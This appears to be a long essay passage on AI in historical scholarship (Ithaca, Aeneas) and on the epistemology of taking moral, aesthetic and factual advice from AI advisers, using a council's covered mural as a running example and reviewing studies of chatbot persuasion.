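To test Ithaca, Assael and colleagues hid between one and ten characters in undamaged passages, so that they knew the right answer. Two graduate students with seven years' training in the field tried to restore the texts, searching Ithaca's training collection for parallels. They completed about 50 restorations in two hours and got 25 per cent exactly right. Ithaca alone got 62 per cent right. When the students could see its 20 suggestions, they got 72 per cent right.

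The students evidently improved on Ithaca's own ranking. Ithaca's list included the right answer for 78 per cent of the full set of test texts. If the same was true of the students' texts, and they always chose from the list, they picked the right answer about nine times out of ten when it was listed. Ithaca ranked it first in about eight out of ten such cases. But two students are a very small sample, and Assael and colleagues say the experiment was not a direct comparison of historians with machines. A historian normally considers the object itself and where it came from, which Ithaca cannot do.

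The study of Aeneas was larger. Google DeepMind reports that 23 historians worked on 60 inscriptions, first unaided, then with either the parallels alone or both the parallels and the system's predictions. Evans (2025) explains in *AI for the ancient world* that the historians ranged from master's students to professors and worked under time pressure. Historians working alone got 39 per cent of characters wrong when restoring texts, according to ZME Science's *Google's DeepMind builds AI that helps archaeologists piece together Roman writings*. With the predictions they got 21 per cent wrong, a lower error rate than Aeneas had alone.

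Historians and Aeneas together did best at restoration and place of origin, but not at dating. The Debrief's *Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist* gives an average dating error of 31 years for historians alone, 14 for historians who had seen the parallels, and 13 for Aeneas alone. Historians improved greatly with Aeneas's help but did no better than the model alone, much as Meehl would have expected for a question of this type.

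These figures probably overstate the tool's benefit a little. A time limit favours anything that speeds up searching, and because the unaided attempt came first, some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the text. The dating error was also measured against dates that historians had given the inscriptions, and those can be wrong. Evans, who works on ancient history at Macquarie University in Australia, reports that the historians found the parallels a useful starting point in 90 per cent of cases. He also reports that their confidence rose by 44 per cent, which is welcome only if it rose mainly where their answers were right.

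One participant said the parallels had completely changed their perception of an inscription by drawing attention to details that mattered for both its text and its date. This is more interesting than a gain in accuracy because the historian presumably did the interpreting, but would have interpreted the inscription differently without the search.

Evans thinks that filling gaps, the most striking thing Aeneas does, is probably the least useful for research, because a speculative restoration can lead unwary readers to unsafe conclusions. The writer Jason Colavito gave Aeneas about two-thirds of a complete inscription from Germany. Aeneas identified the style and approximate date and filled in common words correctly, but he told The Debrief that its names and numbers were "not even close". These errors are unsurprising, because many Roman inscriptions follow formulas that don't determine who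 died or at what age, though a historian may want exactly those details.

### What a date or a parallel leaves open

Assael and colleagues also applied Ithaca to a dispute about the dates of a group of Athenian decrees. Historians had traditionally placed them before 446/5 BC because the letter sigma in them has three strokes. More recent scholars doubted this and moved many of the decrees to the 420s. The researchers removed the disputed texts from the training data and then used Ithaca to date them. The average of its estimates was 421 BC. Its estimates differed from the newer dates by an average of 5 years, compared with 27 years for the traditional dates.

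The result supports the later dating, but it isn't independent evidence of the kind a newly discovered document would provide. Ithaca was trained on other inscriptions that scholars had dated and partly restored. Editors print their restorations in square brackets, and historians have long warned against "history from square brackets", which treats an editor's guess as if it were carved on the stone. Assael and colleagues reply that Ithaca only proposes possibilities and that its reasoning is no more circular than any scholar's. This is fair if Ithaca is compared with a single scholar. But Dumouchel points out that a single system applies the same point of view to every case. If most specialists came to rely on the same model, they could all inherit the same mistake, whereas scholars who work separately have some chance of correcting one another.

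Historians use the decrees as evidence of how Athens controlled its allies. The early dates put the decrees in the time of Pericles, the city's leading statesman, but if the later dates are right, most of them come after his death, during the long war with Sparta. Harsh terms would then be easier to explain as a wartime measure, but the dates wouldn't prove that explanation, because cities at war also do things they wanted to do before the war. A historian would still have to compare the decrees with other evidence and decide which explanation accounts for more of it.

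Aeneas gave two likely periods for the *Res Gestae Divi Augusti*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements, with a smaller peak around 10–1 BC and a larger one between AD 10 and 20. Augustus died in AD 14. Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription* explains that the peaks match the two sides of an old disagreement among scholars. Thea Sommerschield, who helped lead the project, takes this match as a sign that Aeneas works well on such questions. Giving both periods is certainly better than giving a single date that hides the doubt. But the probabilities don't show whether Augustus wrote the text at one time and the evidence is mixed, or whether he drafted it early and revised it late.

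Aeneas also found that the text shares subtle features of language with Roman legal documents, but historians still have to explain why. Augustus may have wanted the authority of the law, or his secretaries may simply have written as officials did. Augustus begins by saying that at nineteen he raised an army at his own expense and freed the state from the tyranny of a faction. He doesn't name Mark Antony, whom he fought and later joined in power. To interpret this omission, a reader has to consider what Augustus wanted, what Romans already knew and what they could safely say. Jonathan Prag, an Oxford historian who worked on Aeneas, says in Crossreads' *Aeneas* that in this field "the answers are not black and white".

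None of this proves that machines cannot interpret history. A language model can write a plausible essay on why Augustus left Antony out, and some historians might learn from it. But nobody can score the essay the way Assael and colleagues scored their model, by hiding known letters and counting how often it restored them correctly. Other historians would have to assess the essay by arguing about it, which takes the same kind of judgement as writing a good one.

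The council's dating score also doesn't settle who painted the hedge or why, which is what people care about. Suppose the score is right and the hedge was painted after 1950. The mural's original painter is then less likely to have added it, although he may have still been alive and come back. An earlier council is more likely to be responsible, but it may only have been hiding a damp patch. An old invoice in the city archive would help more than a more precise version of the 0.8 score. Even if the invoice showed that officials covered the four figures out of shame, the present council would still have to decide whether to finish what they began or leave the hedge on view as a record of how the city once dealt with the complaint.

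## Moral and aesthetic advice from a machine

The council's adviser has already recommended putting up a removable screen for the mural. A councillor with a long agenda might want to take its word for this. People routinely take one another's word, as when a traveller reads that her train leaves at 9.14 and believes it, and nobody expects her to work out the timetable herself. But many people would think less of a councillor who voted for the screen only because somebody told her it was right, or who called the mural ugly without having seen it.

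Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, uses "pure moral testimony" to mean a moral claim given without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". She sees nothing odd in asking a friend whether animals can suffer, or in weighing the friend's arguments. She asks why it seems wrong to accept the friend's moral claim without reasons, if the friend is reliable and one could gain moral knowledge that way.

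### Being right without knowing why

Hills's answer depends on the difference between knowing that something is right and understanding why. She describes understanding as a set of abilities. A councillor who understands why the city should cover the mural can follow somebody else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reasons and, given the conclusion, identify the reasons for it. She can also do this for a similar case, such as a mural in which farm workers had caricatured themselves. People rarely acquire these abilities by hearing a verdict.

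Her case against relying on pure moral testimony has three premises:

1. Someone who relies on it can learn that an act is right, but doesn't thereby understand why.
2. An act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right.
3. Nobody can act for reasons that she doesn't grasp.
4. So someone who acts on pure moral testimony may do the right thing, but her act lacks moral worth.

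Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him he should. He may mean well, but he depends on another person's grasp of why cheating is wrong.

In *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, a talk at the Australian National University, McGrath (2026) defends a similar explanation and applies it to artificial moral advisers. She holds that pure deference leaves people unable to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Williamson, one of her opponents, argued in 2025 that unease about moral deference is only a local cultural preference for autonomy.

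The premise about moral worth can be disputed. A patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it seems to have a perfectly good reason, and the philosopher Julia Markovits argues that acting on moral testimony can be like this. Hills replies that the doctor still has expertise the patient lacks. That is true, but the comparison also makes the lack seem less serious, since nobody thinks the patient did anything wrong.

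*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. Sliwa starts with a couple planning a wedding who wonder whether it would be fair to ask his parents, who are richer, to pay more than hers. They ask a friend whose judgement they trust. They may already know that his parents would gladly pay, in which case they are asking only about fairness. Asking is sensible because the friend, unlike the couple, has nothing to gain from either answer. The friend may also be better at recognising unfairness, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Sliwa argues that taking such advice often means relying on moral testimony, so there can't be a general objection to moral testimony.

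She then gives other explanations of the cases that trouble people. In one, a man sees a drowning child and telephones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. People are disturbed that he had to ask. In another, a woman takes a friend's word that eating meat is wrong. This is troubling because the question is too controversial for her to assume that any one friend is right.

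Sliwa's argument is weakest where it equates advice with testimony, because a good friend usually gives a reason, and the couple may see its force as soon as they hear it. But she and Hills disagree less than they first seem to, because Hills accepts that relying on moral testimony can be less than ideal without being wrong. Hills cites the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should sometimes believe women who tell him that another man is sexist, even when he can't see why. Sliwa's own point about controversy also counts against deferring to anyone on whether to cover the mural, since informed people disagree about such cases.

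### Having to see for oneself

Kant wrote in 1790 that if a man doesn't find a building beautiful, a hundred voices praising it won't force him to agree inwardly. The British philosopher Richard Wollheim later named this idea the acquaintance principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) explains, Wollheim held that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and that people can hardly ever pass them on. If the principle is true, someone who has only heard that a picture is graceful isn't yet in a position to judge it graceful, because she hasn't experienced it herself.

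Taken literally, the acquaintance principle would rule out judging a painting from a photograph. The philosopher Errol Lord suggests that people need acquaintance only with the aesthetic quality they are judging, which a good reproduction can also have. Malcolm Budd rejects more of the principle. According to the International Lexicon of Aesthetics' *Acquaintance Principle*, he argues that people must engage with a work directly to appreciate its gracefulness, but can know at second hand that it is graceful. Jon Robson's book *Aesthetic Testimony* (2022) goes further and puts testimony about art on a par with testimony about anything else, according to the New Books Network. Defenders of aesthetic testimony can still accept that it never supplies the experience of the work.

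Nguyen argues in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* that even first-hand experience isn't enough. He imagines Brandon, who visits museums only with an audio tour. Brandon looks at every painting and detail the tour mentions, and accepts each judgement only when he can see the quality for himself. He never looks at anything else or forms an opinion without a guide. Nguyen compares him with Kate, who thinks hard about every film she watches but sometimes judges films she hasn't seen, based on the director's other work. Those judgements are unfounded, but Nguyen thinks Kate's aesthetic life is still going much better than Brandon's, even though he has seen everything he talks about.

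Nguyen explains the difference as follows:

1. People who appreciate art try to reach correct judgements about it.
2. The main value of appreciation lies in the activity of looking, interpreting and reconsidering, and not in having correct judgements at the end.
3. Deferring to someone else cuts this activity short or hands part of it over.
4. So deferring defeats the purpose of appreciation, even if the borrowed judgement is correct.

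Nguyen compares this to playing a game. He and his spouse both try to win at board games, but neither secretly studies strategy guides, because a one-sided match would be dull. They try to win in order to have a good contest. Similarly, friends who disagree about the animated film *Paprika* gain little by learning that 83 per cent of critics liked it. Reading a few good critics and watching the film again would make the argument longer and better.

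Nguyen's account explains why a visitor to the lobby should look at the mural for herself. It explains less well why a councillor should, at least when she is voting. She is then deciding what the city will do, and a wrong belief about whether the mural mocks the founders or the workers could lead to a bad decision. So she has some reason to rely on people who see more in pictures than she does, if she can identify them.

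### An expert, a book and a model

Suppose that an ethicist, a handbook on public art and a language model would each be right about nine in ten disputes like this one. If the councillor adopts a bare verdict from any of them, Hills's objection is the same, that the councillor has an answer without understanding it. The source matters more if the councillor wants to understand, because the ethicist and the model can answer questions and the handbook can't. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when speaker and listener work on a question together.

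The model's answers may not describe what led to its recommendation, but a councillor can still learn from them. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish deferring to a speaker from being inspired by one. A man can tell his friend that it is raining, in which case she depends on his being trustworthy, or he can point to the window and let her see for herself. In another of their examples, a biologist's colleague always jokes that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think again about her draft, and she finds a real mistake that he knew nothing about. In the same way, a councillor can learn from a consideration that a model produces, even if the model believes nothing, as long as she can assess it herself.

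A bare verdict, by contrast, is only as good as its source. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave four models the same moral conflicts but varied how they told the story and asked for a verdict. The models were fairly steady under superficial changes but highly sensitive to changes in point of view. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), unpleasant but irrelevant passages placed before moral scenarios sometimes made models less likely to choose the kinder action, and pleasant ones sometimes made them more likely to. Psychologists have found similar effects in people, so the ethicist isn't immune either. Still, a model that is right nine times in ten on average might do much worse on files that one side has written.

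The figure is also invented, since there is no record of correct answers about murals from which to measure it.

In aesthetics, a further difference is that the ethicist can visit the lobby, as a critic who wrote about the mural in the handbook presumably did, whereas the model has only descriptions and perhaps a photograph. It is also unclear whether the model experiences anything. Someone who accepts the acquaintance principle should therefore conclude that the model can report what critics thought but has no aesthetic judgement of its own to pass on. Someone who agrees with Robson can judge the model by its track record, like any other source.

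### Verdicts, values and questions

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built Delphi, the best-known machine for moral verdicts, and put it online in 2021. They trained a language model on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations. Users typed in an action and got back a few words, such as "it's rude". Delphi could distinguish helping a friend from helping a friend spread fake news, but users soon found that it would approve of genocide "if it makes everybody happy". For the mural, a system like this would supply only pure moral testimony.

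In 2018, the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a different design. Their artificial moral adviser would take its moral principles from the user, collect the relevant facts, and work out consistently which option best fits those principles. If a councillor ranked respect for the workers' descendants above preserving the picture, the adviser would look for the option that serves this ranking. She would not be deferring to it on everything, because the values would be hers. But someone has to decide what respect requires before applying it, and the descendants might find a screen more insulting than an honest explanation on the wall. If the adviser decides this, it answers much of the moral question for her. And if her values are bad, it will help her act on them more efficiently.

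Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected in 2020 that such an adviser leaves its user with too little to do once she has entered her values. They proposed a Socratic assistant that asks questions instead. It would ask the councillor what she means by "demeaning", point out where her answers conflict, and correct her facts, but leave the conclusion to her. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai favour this design because it helps the user see for herself instead of telling her the answer. In their view, moral enhancement requires better motives, which people don't acquire by following instructions.

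The Socratic design fits Hills's account best, but it does less for the people who, according to Sliwa, most need advice. A councillor whose grandfather sits at the founders' table may answer every question sincerely and still favour the founders. If she knows this about herself, she might do better to take the word of someone with no stake. The assistant also chooses what to ask. If it asks five questions about the painter's intentions and none about the workers, its user may end up like Brandon, seeing for herself, but only where someone has directed her attention.

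### How people rate and follow moral advice

People often like the moral advice that models give. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes *The New York Times*'s column The Ethicist. In the study, 900 people rated the quality of advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they found the model's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but no more nuanced.

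These ratings measure how readers respond to advice, which may have little to do with whether the advice is right. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* replies to a similar experiment, in which readers compared ten pairs of answers from a model and undergraduates, and attributes the model's high ratings to its style. Appiah writes well for a living, so he is harder to beat than an undergraduate, but the opinions of 900 strangers can't establish whether he or the model gave better advice.

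Other experiments measure whether advice changes people's minds. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers both for and against. They showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers, then asked them to judge a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. Participants tended to agree with the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80 per cent said they would have made the same judgement without it.

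Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, point out that few people ever have to decide such a case, and that Krügel's participants read fixed text instead of talking to a chatbot. Their own studies used everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others to test whether people were deferring or responding to reasons. In the first, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than the model but found its advice equally persuasive. In the second, participants interacted with a real model that the researchers had set up to give either sensible or inappropriate advice beforehand. The quality of that earlier advice made no difference to how far people followed the model. In the third, the model supported its recommendation with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, while absurd ones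 may have made the advice less persuasive.

The researchers conclude that people defer one answer at a time, provided the advice seems good enough. This is plausible, but the third study allows another explanation. In everyday dilemmas the reasons are often obvious, so a bare "you should help" may have prompted participants to think of good reasons for themselves. If so, they were inspired, in the sense of the rain example, rather than deferring. Asking them to explain their answers, or to judge a similar case without advice, would help distinguish inspiration from deference, because Hills counts both abilities as signs of understanding.

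### Conversations that shift moral views

Longer conversations can have effects that last for weeks. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never killing an innocent person, and the other from whatever produces the most overall well-being. The researchers measured people's leanings with 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In half of them the harm leads to a better overall outcome, and in the other half it doesn't, so both moral theories reject it. From how often somebody rejects the harm in each half, a standard method calculates an outcome-based leaning *U* and a rule-based leaning *D*:

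$$U = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{no better outcome}) - P(\text{reject} \mid \text{better outcome})$$

$$D = \frac{P(\text{reject} \mid \text{better outcome})}{1 - U}$$

Suppose someone rejects the harm in nine of the ten dilemmas where it achieves too little, and in five of the ten where it achieves more. Then *U* is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and *D* is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. She pays some attention to outcomes but mostly rejects harm when she isn't judging by them.

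In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them a week later with one of the chatbots, and judged them alone again after two more weeks. Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for. The two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based leaning and 0.98 in outcome-based leaning right after the conversations, and still by 0.53 and 0.73 two weeks later. Lyu and colleagues infer that people had internalised the arguments. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may instead have remembered their earlier answers.

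A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group without a chatbot. Participants also rated 11 policies that the chatbots were not designed to discuss, including legal euthanasia, gun restrictions and the death penalty. The increase in rule-based leaning produced by the rule-based chatbot was associated with less willingness to vote for all 11. The researchers suggest that people who worry about breaking moral rules see approving a new policy as riskier than leaving things alone. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect on policy views. These results are estimates of how much influence passed through the change in moral leaning, which is weaker evidence than a plain difference between groups.

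In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five. Among the 26 people with data for both directions, low ratings rose on average from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later, while high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings hardly changed for acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot.

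Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, some of this movement could have happened anyway, since extreme ratings tend to become less extreme on a second try. Teng and colleagues say their further analyses rule this out. They also found that participants rated the two chatbots as equally convincing, and infer that people hadn't noticed the persuasion. These ratings are an indirect measure, since someone can notice an attempt to persuade her and not mind.

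In both studies, participants made the final judgement themselves after a discussion, and many may have seen the force of the arguments, which would satisfy the requirement to respond to reasons. But if a conversation can make the same person stricter about one act and more lenient about another, depending on instructions she hasn't seen, it is poor evidence that she is nearer the truth. A Socratic assistant would have the same weakness if its developers or its training slanted its questions towards one view.

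### Predicting a person's taste

*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) reports that AI systems predicted a person's ratings of images better than other people could, partly by interviewing that person about their taste. Human predictors tended to err towards their own ratings. The systems' errors were also smaller than the variation in people's own ratings over time, so a system may predict someone's rating of a picture today better than that person's rating from another day would.

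This could be useful to someone choosing which exhibition to visit, but it doesn't tell her whether the pictures are any good. It resembles Kate's guesses about films she hasn't seen, except that the user hasn't made the guess herself. The paper warns that such systems could oversimplify people's values and fix them in place. Nguyen gives an example of what people could lose. He lived on fast food and frozen dinners until he travelled with a friend who knew about food. Afterwards he enjoyed far fewer of the meals available in his small town, but he thinks his aesthetic life had improved. A system that predicted his ratings from his old ones would probably have kept recommending frozen dinners.

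### Advice about the mural

A councillor who wants to know whether the caricatures demean the workers is in a position similar to Peter's. She may oppose such insults and still fail to see this one. By Sliwa's reasoning, she should give weight to the judgement of people with more practice in recognising them. The workers' descendants are better candidates than the adviser, whose only information about such insults comes from what others have written. The descendants could still be wrong about what the city should do, because that also depends on what it owes other residents and the painter.

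On that larger question she can use the adviser's two pages as a list of considerations and ignore the recommendation at the end. The staff can also have someone rewrite the file from the painter's family's point of view and resubmit it. If the adviser then recommends leaving the mural uncovered, its verdict depended on who told the story. Lyu and colleagues found that people who had become more attached to rules were warier of every new proposal, so the councillors could watch for this effect if the adviser's reasons appeal mostly to rules against doing wrong. A screen and a move to a museum are both new proposals, while leaving the caricatures on the wall isn't.

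To judge the picture aesthetically, the councillors should see it in the lobby, preferably before they read the adviser's opinion of it. The adviser could then help by pointing out details. If it remarks that the founders' plates are empty while the workers carry full baskets, a councillor can check this and ask herself whether it makes the founders look ridiculous. She can then look for something the adviser didn't mention. Residents need the same chance if they are to argue with the council about what the picture means, and a screen in front of it would leave them with only photographs.

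## Reading an instrument, taking someone's word, and when to defer

A member of the council's staff wants to know when somebody painted the hedge over four of the mural's figures. The dating score gives a probability of 0.8 that this happened after 1950. The adviser mentions, in two pages of text, that the city redecorated the lobby in 1962. She can't check either before the meeting, so she has to decide how far to rely on them. Hardly anyone objects to taking a date from someone else, though some philosophers object to taking moral or aesthetic conclusions that way.

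### Gauges and speakers

Philosophers have two standard models of how people get beliefs from an outside source. A driver's belief that her tank is half full is instrument-based if she got it by reading the fuel gauge, and testimony-based if she got it from her husband telling her. Testimony means telling someone something in a way that invites them to take the speaker's word for it.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief* that these cases call for different kinds of assessment. If the husband was guessing, his carelessness is a defect in how his wife formed her belief, even if she had good reason to trust him. Goldberg therefore thinks that the process behind her belief extends to her husband. He thinks such a process does not extend to mere mechanisms such as clocks. A clock can be slow or broken, but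 nobody can criticise it for reaching a conclusion on poor evidence.

Speakers can also take responsibility for the truth of what they say. Goldberg (2010), in *Assertion, Testimony, and the Epistemic Significance of Speech*, quotes Richard Moran, who describes an assertion as the speaker's "guarantee" of its truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Moran and others add that a hearer may gain a right to complain to the speaker if the claim proves false. A driver who runs out of petrol while the gauge shows half a tank has no such right against the gauge, though the driver can complain to the garage.

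Ernest Sosa, another American philosopher, thinks the two models have much more in common. He argued in 2006, as Freiman and Miller (2020) explain in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, that learning from testimony is one way of learning from an instrument. Language is a device for finding out what other people think, and a good witness, like a good gauge, regularly indicates the truth. People can gain knowledge from this regularity without being able to explain it, just as they rely on satellite navigation with little idea of how it works.

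Freiman and Miller object that people often say false things, so nobody would gain knowledge from testimony if that required testimony to be generally reliable. Sosa could reply that a hearer usually relies on a particular person about a particular subject, not on testimony in general. They also object that no instrument is perfectly accurate. Even the atomic clocks behind standard time tick at slightly different rates, so the International Bureau of Weights and Measures takes a weighted average of them. Early water and mercury thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists adjusted them until they agreed as closely as possible, then used the best ones as the standard for the next generation. So even a trusted gauge is trusted because people compared it with others and corrected it.

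Goldberg gives an example that falls between the two models. A woman with extremely high standards rarely asserts anything, but she sometimes speculates. One of her listeners has kept a record of her speculations and knows they are right more often than most people's assertions, so he believes them. Goldberg counts this as testimony, although the woman guarantees nothing. But he adds that the less a speaker commits herself, the more work the hearer has to do to know that what she says is true.

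People who use an AI adviser are in much the same position as this listener. The adviser's sentences look like assertions, but nobody has shown that it can vouch for them. The user therefore needs another reason to believe them, such as a record of how often the adviser has been right.

### Freiman's third category

*Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) argues that getting a belief from a chatbot is neither like reading an instrument nor like taking someone's word. Theories of instruments deal with signs such as needles and coloured lights. We can use them to explain how a full battery turns a charger's light green, and to assess whether the light and the owner's eyes are reliable. But they were not made for examining the content of sentences, which is what matters when a chatbot spreads a falsehood or a sexist stereotype.

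Theories of testimony do deal with sentences, but they usually assume that the source intends to tell somebody something, is open to criticism for what it says, and can be trusted in the way people trust one another. Freiman thinks machines meet none of these conditions. He also rejects the idea that a chatbot's answer might be the collective testimony of everyone who wrote its training text, because those people never intended to tell the user anything. So even if Farrell and colleagues are right that a large model lets people draw on what others have written, the writers are not testifying to its users.

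Freiman therefore proposes a third category, "technology-based belief", for beliefs that people form from sentences produced by a non-human source. He prefers this to counting machines as testifiers because he wants to keep the distinction between people and machines in matters such as trust and responsibility.

On this scheme, the staff member's belief about the hedge is instrument-based if she gets it from the score, and her belief about the redecoration is technology-based. The scheme is easy to apply, but she can't use it to decide whether to hold either belief. Iizuka (2024) points out in *Taking It Not at Face Value* that Freiman doesn't say when a technology-based belief is justified. A belief's category also depends on how the software presents its result. If the dating software printed "The overpainting probably dates from after 1950" instead of 0.8, her belief would change category,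 although the evidence and the calculation would be the same.

The British philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, whom Freiman and Miller quote, calls automatic announcements at stations and airports "fake testimony". But she thinks a traveller who finds out they are automated still has her reason to believe the departure time, because the machine relays what is known. The adviser's remark about 1962 may also relay something an archivist once established. But a language model can make up a date in the same confident style, so the staff member can't tell from the wording whether anybody ever knew it.

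### Taking an output at face value

Shun Iizuka, a philosopher at the University of Tokyo, classifies beliefs by how the recipient uses a source's output. A recipient who believes exactly what the output states regards the source as a testifier, while one who infers something else from it regards the source as an instrument.

Iizuka gives the example of a clock that he sets ten minutes fast so that he won't be late. When it shows 1.55, he knows it is about 1.45. The clock is useful even though it is always wrong, because the error is always the same. He concludes that an instrument needs stability, meaning that its output varies with the facts in a constant way. Its user also has to know this pattern and be good at correcting for it.

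People can treat one another this way too. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, the investor Joseph Kennedy decided to sell his shares after hearing a shoeshine boy recommend some shortly before the crash of 1929. He learned something from the boy's advice without believing it. Iizuka says treating a person this way can be dishonest, since it fails to respect them as someone trying to tell the truth, but he sees no such problem with current AI systems. Users can also ask a system the same question many times with small variations, and millions of them can share what they learn about its quirks. Iizuka noticed that ChatGPT often translated "defeat", a technical term in the theory of knowledge, with a Japanese word for losing a contest or a lawsuit. Once he knew this, he could correct it himself.

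When users do take an output at face value, they can still filter out statements that look wrong. Iizuka shows with a simple formula how much this could help. Let *a* be the probability that the source's statement is true, and *b* the probability that the user classifies a statement correctly, whether it is true or false. She believes only the statements that she classifies as true. The probability that one of her beliefs is true is then

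$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{believed}) = \frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

If the source is right 60 per cent of the time and the user's filter is right 90 per cent of the time, about 93 per cent of the claims the user accepts will be true (0.54 / 0.58). So a careful user could get mostly true beliefs from a mediocre source.

But someone who can sort true statements from false ones nine times out of ten already knows a good deal about the subject. If her filter is no better than a coin toss, *b* is 0.5 and the formula gives 60 per cent, the same as the source alone. Iizuka accepts that nobody yet knew how well people's filters work on AI. He adds that people who unconsciously treat a program as a person may look for the wrong warning signs.

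His classification suits the dating score well. Suppose the staff test it on overpaintings whose dates they know, and find that only about 60 per cent of those scored 0.8 are later than 1950. They can then read 0.8 as 0.6, much as Iizuka reads his clock. They could do something similar with the adviser if they noticed that it tends to give the year a council approved a project instead of the year the work took place. But the adviser is probably much less stable than a clock. Its answers may depend on the wording of the question, and its developer may replace the underlying model, so that the staff's list of quirks goes out of date.

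Iizuka's account describes how people treat a system and gives conditions under which treating it that way produces justified beliefs, but it doesn't provide anyone who answers for what the system says. If the staff member takes the adviser's word for 1962 and it is wrong, treating the adviser as a testifier doesn't give her anyone to hold responsible.

### Treating the adviser as if it testified

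Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, argues that philosophers should spend less effort on new categories, because categories like Freiman's do little to answer practical questions, such as which of two AI systems to believe, and can exclude cases they should cover. In later work, Freiman defined "AI-testimony" partly as output that no human was directly involved in producing. Bell imagines a student who asks several language models for an essay on the fall of the Soviet Union and hands in the one she likes best. Her professor realises that a model wrote it, but learns something from it about Soviet media. This looks like an interesting case of learning from AI, but the definition may exclude it because the student chose the essay.

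Bell proposes that philosophers model an AI system as a human testifier, without claiming that it is one, as a chemist might model atoms with wooden balls. He adapts an account by Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, of when such an analogy supports a conclusion:

1. The model and the real thing have similar observable features.
2. In the model, those features produce or justify the property one is interested in.
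3. No known difference between the two would stop them from doing so in the real thing.

A layperson choosing between two human experts on an unfamiliar subject can look at their track records, their interests and biases, and whether other experts agree with them. Bell argues that these criteria matter because they indicate who is likely to be right, whether or not the expert has intentions or feelings. So they should also help people choose between two AI systems. If the first analogy with a human expert fails, people can adjust it. For a medical chatbot with a flat manner, for example, they can imagine a nurse who lacks the usual emotional responses.

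To judge the 1962 date, the staff member can ask about the adviser what she would ask about a human researcher who gave her that date, such as whether he had seen the city's records and how often his dates had proved right. The analogy doesn't show that the adviser would owe her an apology if the date were wrong, because that depends on capacities it may not have. The staff can test the dating score as they would a gauge, so comparing it to a speaker adds little.

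Bell's third condition is harder to apply than it looks. Agreement among experts is good evidence if they reached their views separately, but two language models may have learned from much of the same text and share its mistakes. Philosophers also disagree about which differences matter. An AI adviser's lack of intentions is irrelevant if Sosa is right that reliability is what makes a source reasonable to believe, but it may be decisive if Moran is right that a speaker's guarantee is the core of testimony. Bell's method can't settle this older dispute, but people can still use it to choose between sources.

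### The argument for replacing one's own reasons

People who have found a source better than themselves must still decide what to do with their own opinions. Deference means adopting another's verdict because it is theirs, without relying on one's own assessment of the case. The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks this is the rational response to an authority. According to *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), which criticises her view, she holds that someone who realises that an authority believes something should believe it too, and that the authority's belief should replace all of that person's earlier reasons on the matter. Philosophers call this view preemption.

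The main argument for it, which Zagzebski developed from the work of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, concerns track records:

1. The authority is right more often than I am.
2. If I always adopt its verdict, I will be right as often as it is.
3. If I weigh its verdict against my own reasons, I will sometimes end up with a different answer, and will then usually be wrong.
4. So I should adopt its verdict and set my own reasons aside.

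Suppose the staff have a list of 100 yes-or-no questions of fact about the city's buildings. The adviser gets 90 right and the staff member, working alone, gets 70 right. Assume also that their mistakes are unrelated, so she is right equally often whether the adviser is right or wrong. The table shows how their answers combine.

| | She is right | She is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser is right | 63 | 27 | 90 |
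| Adviser is wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

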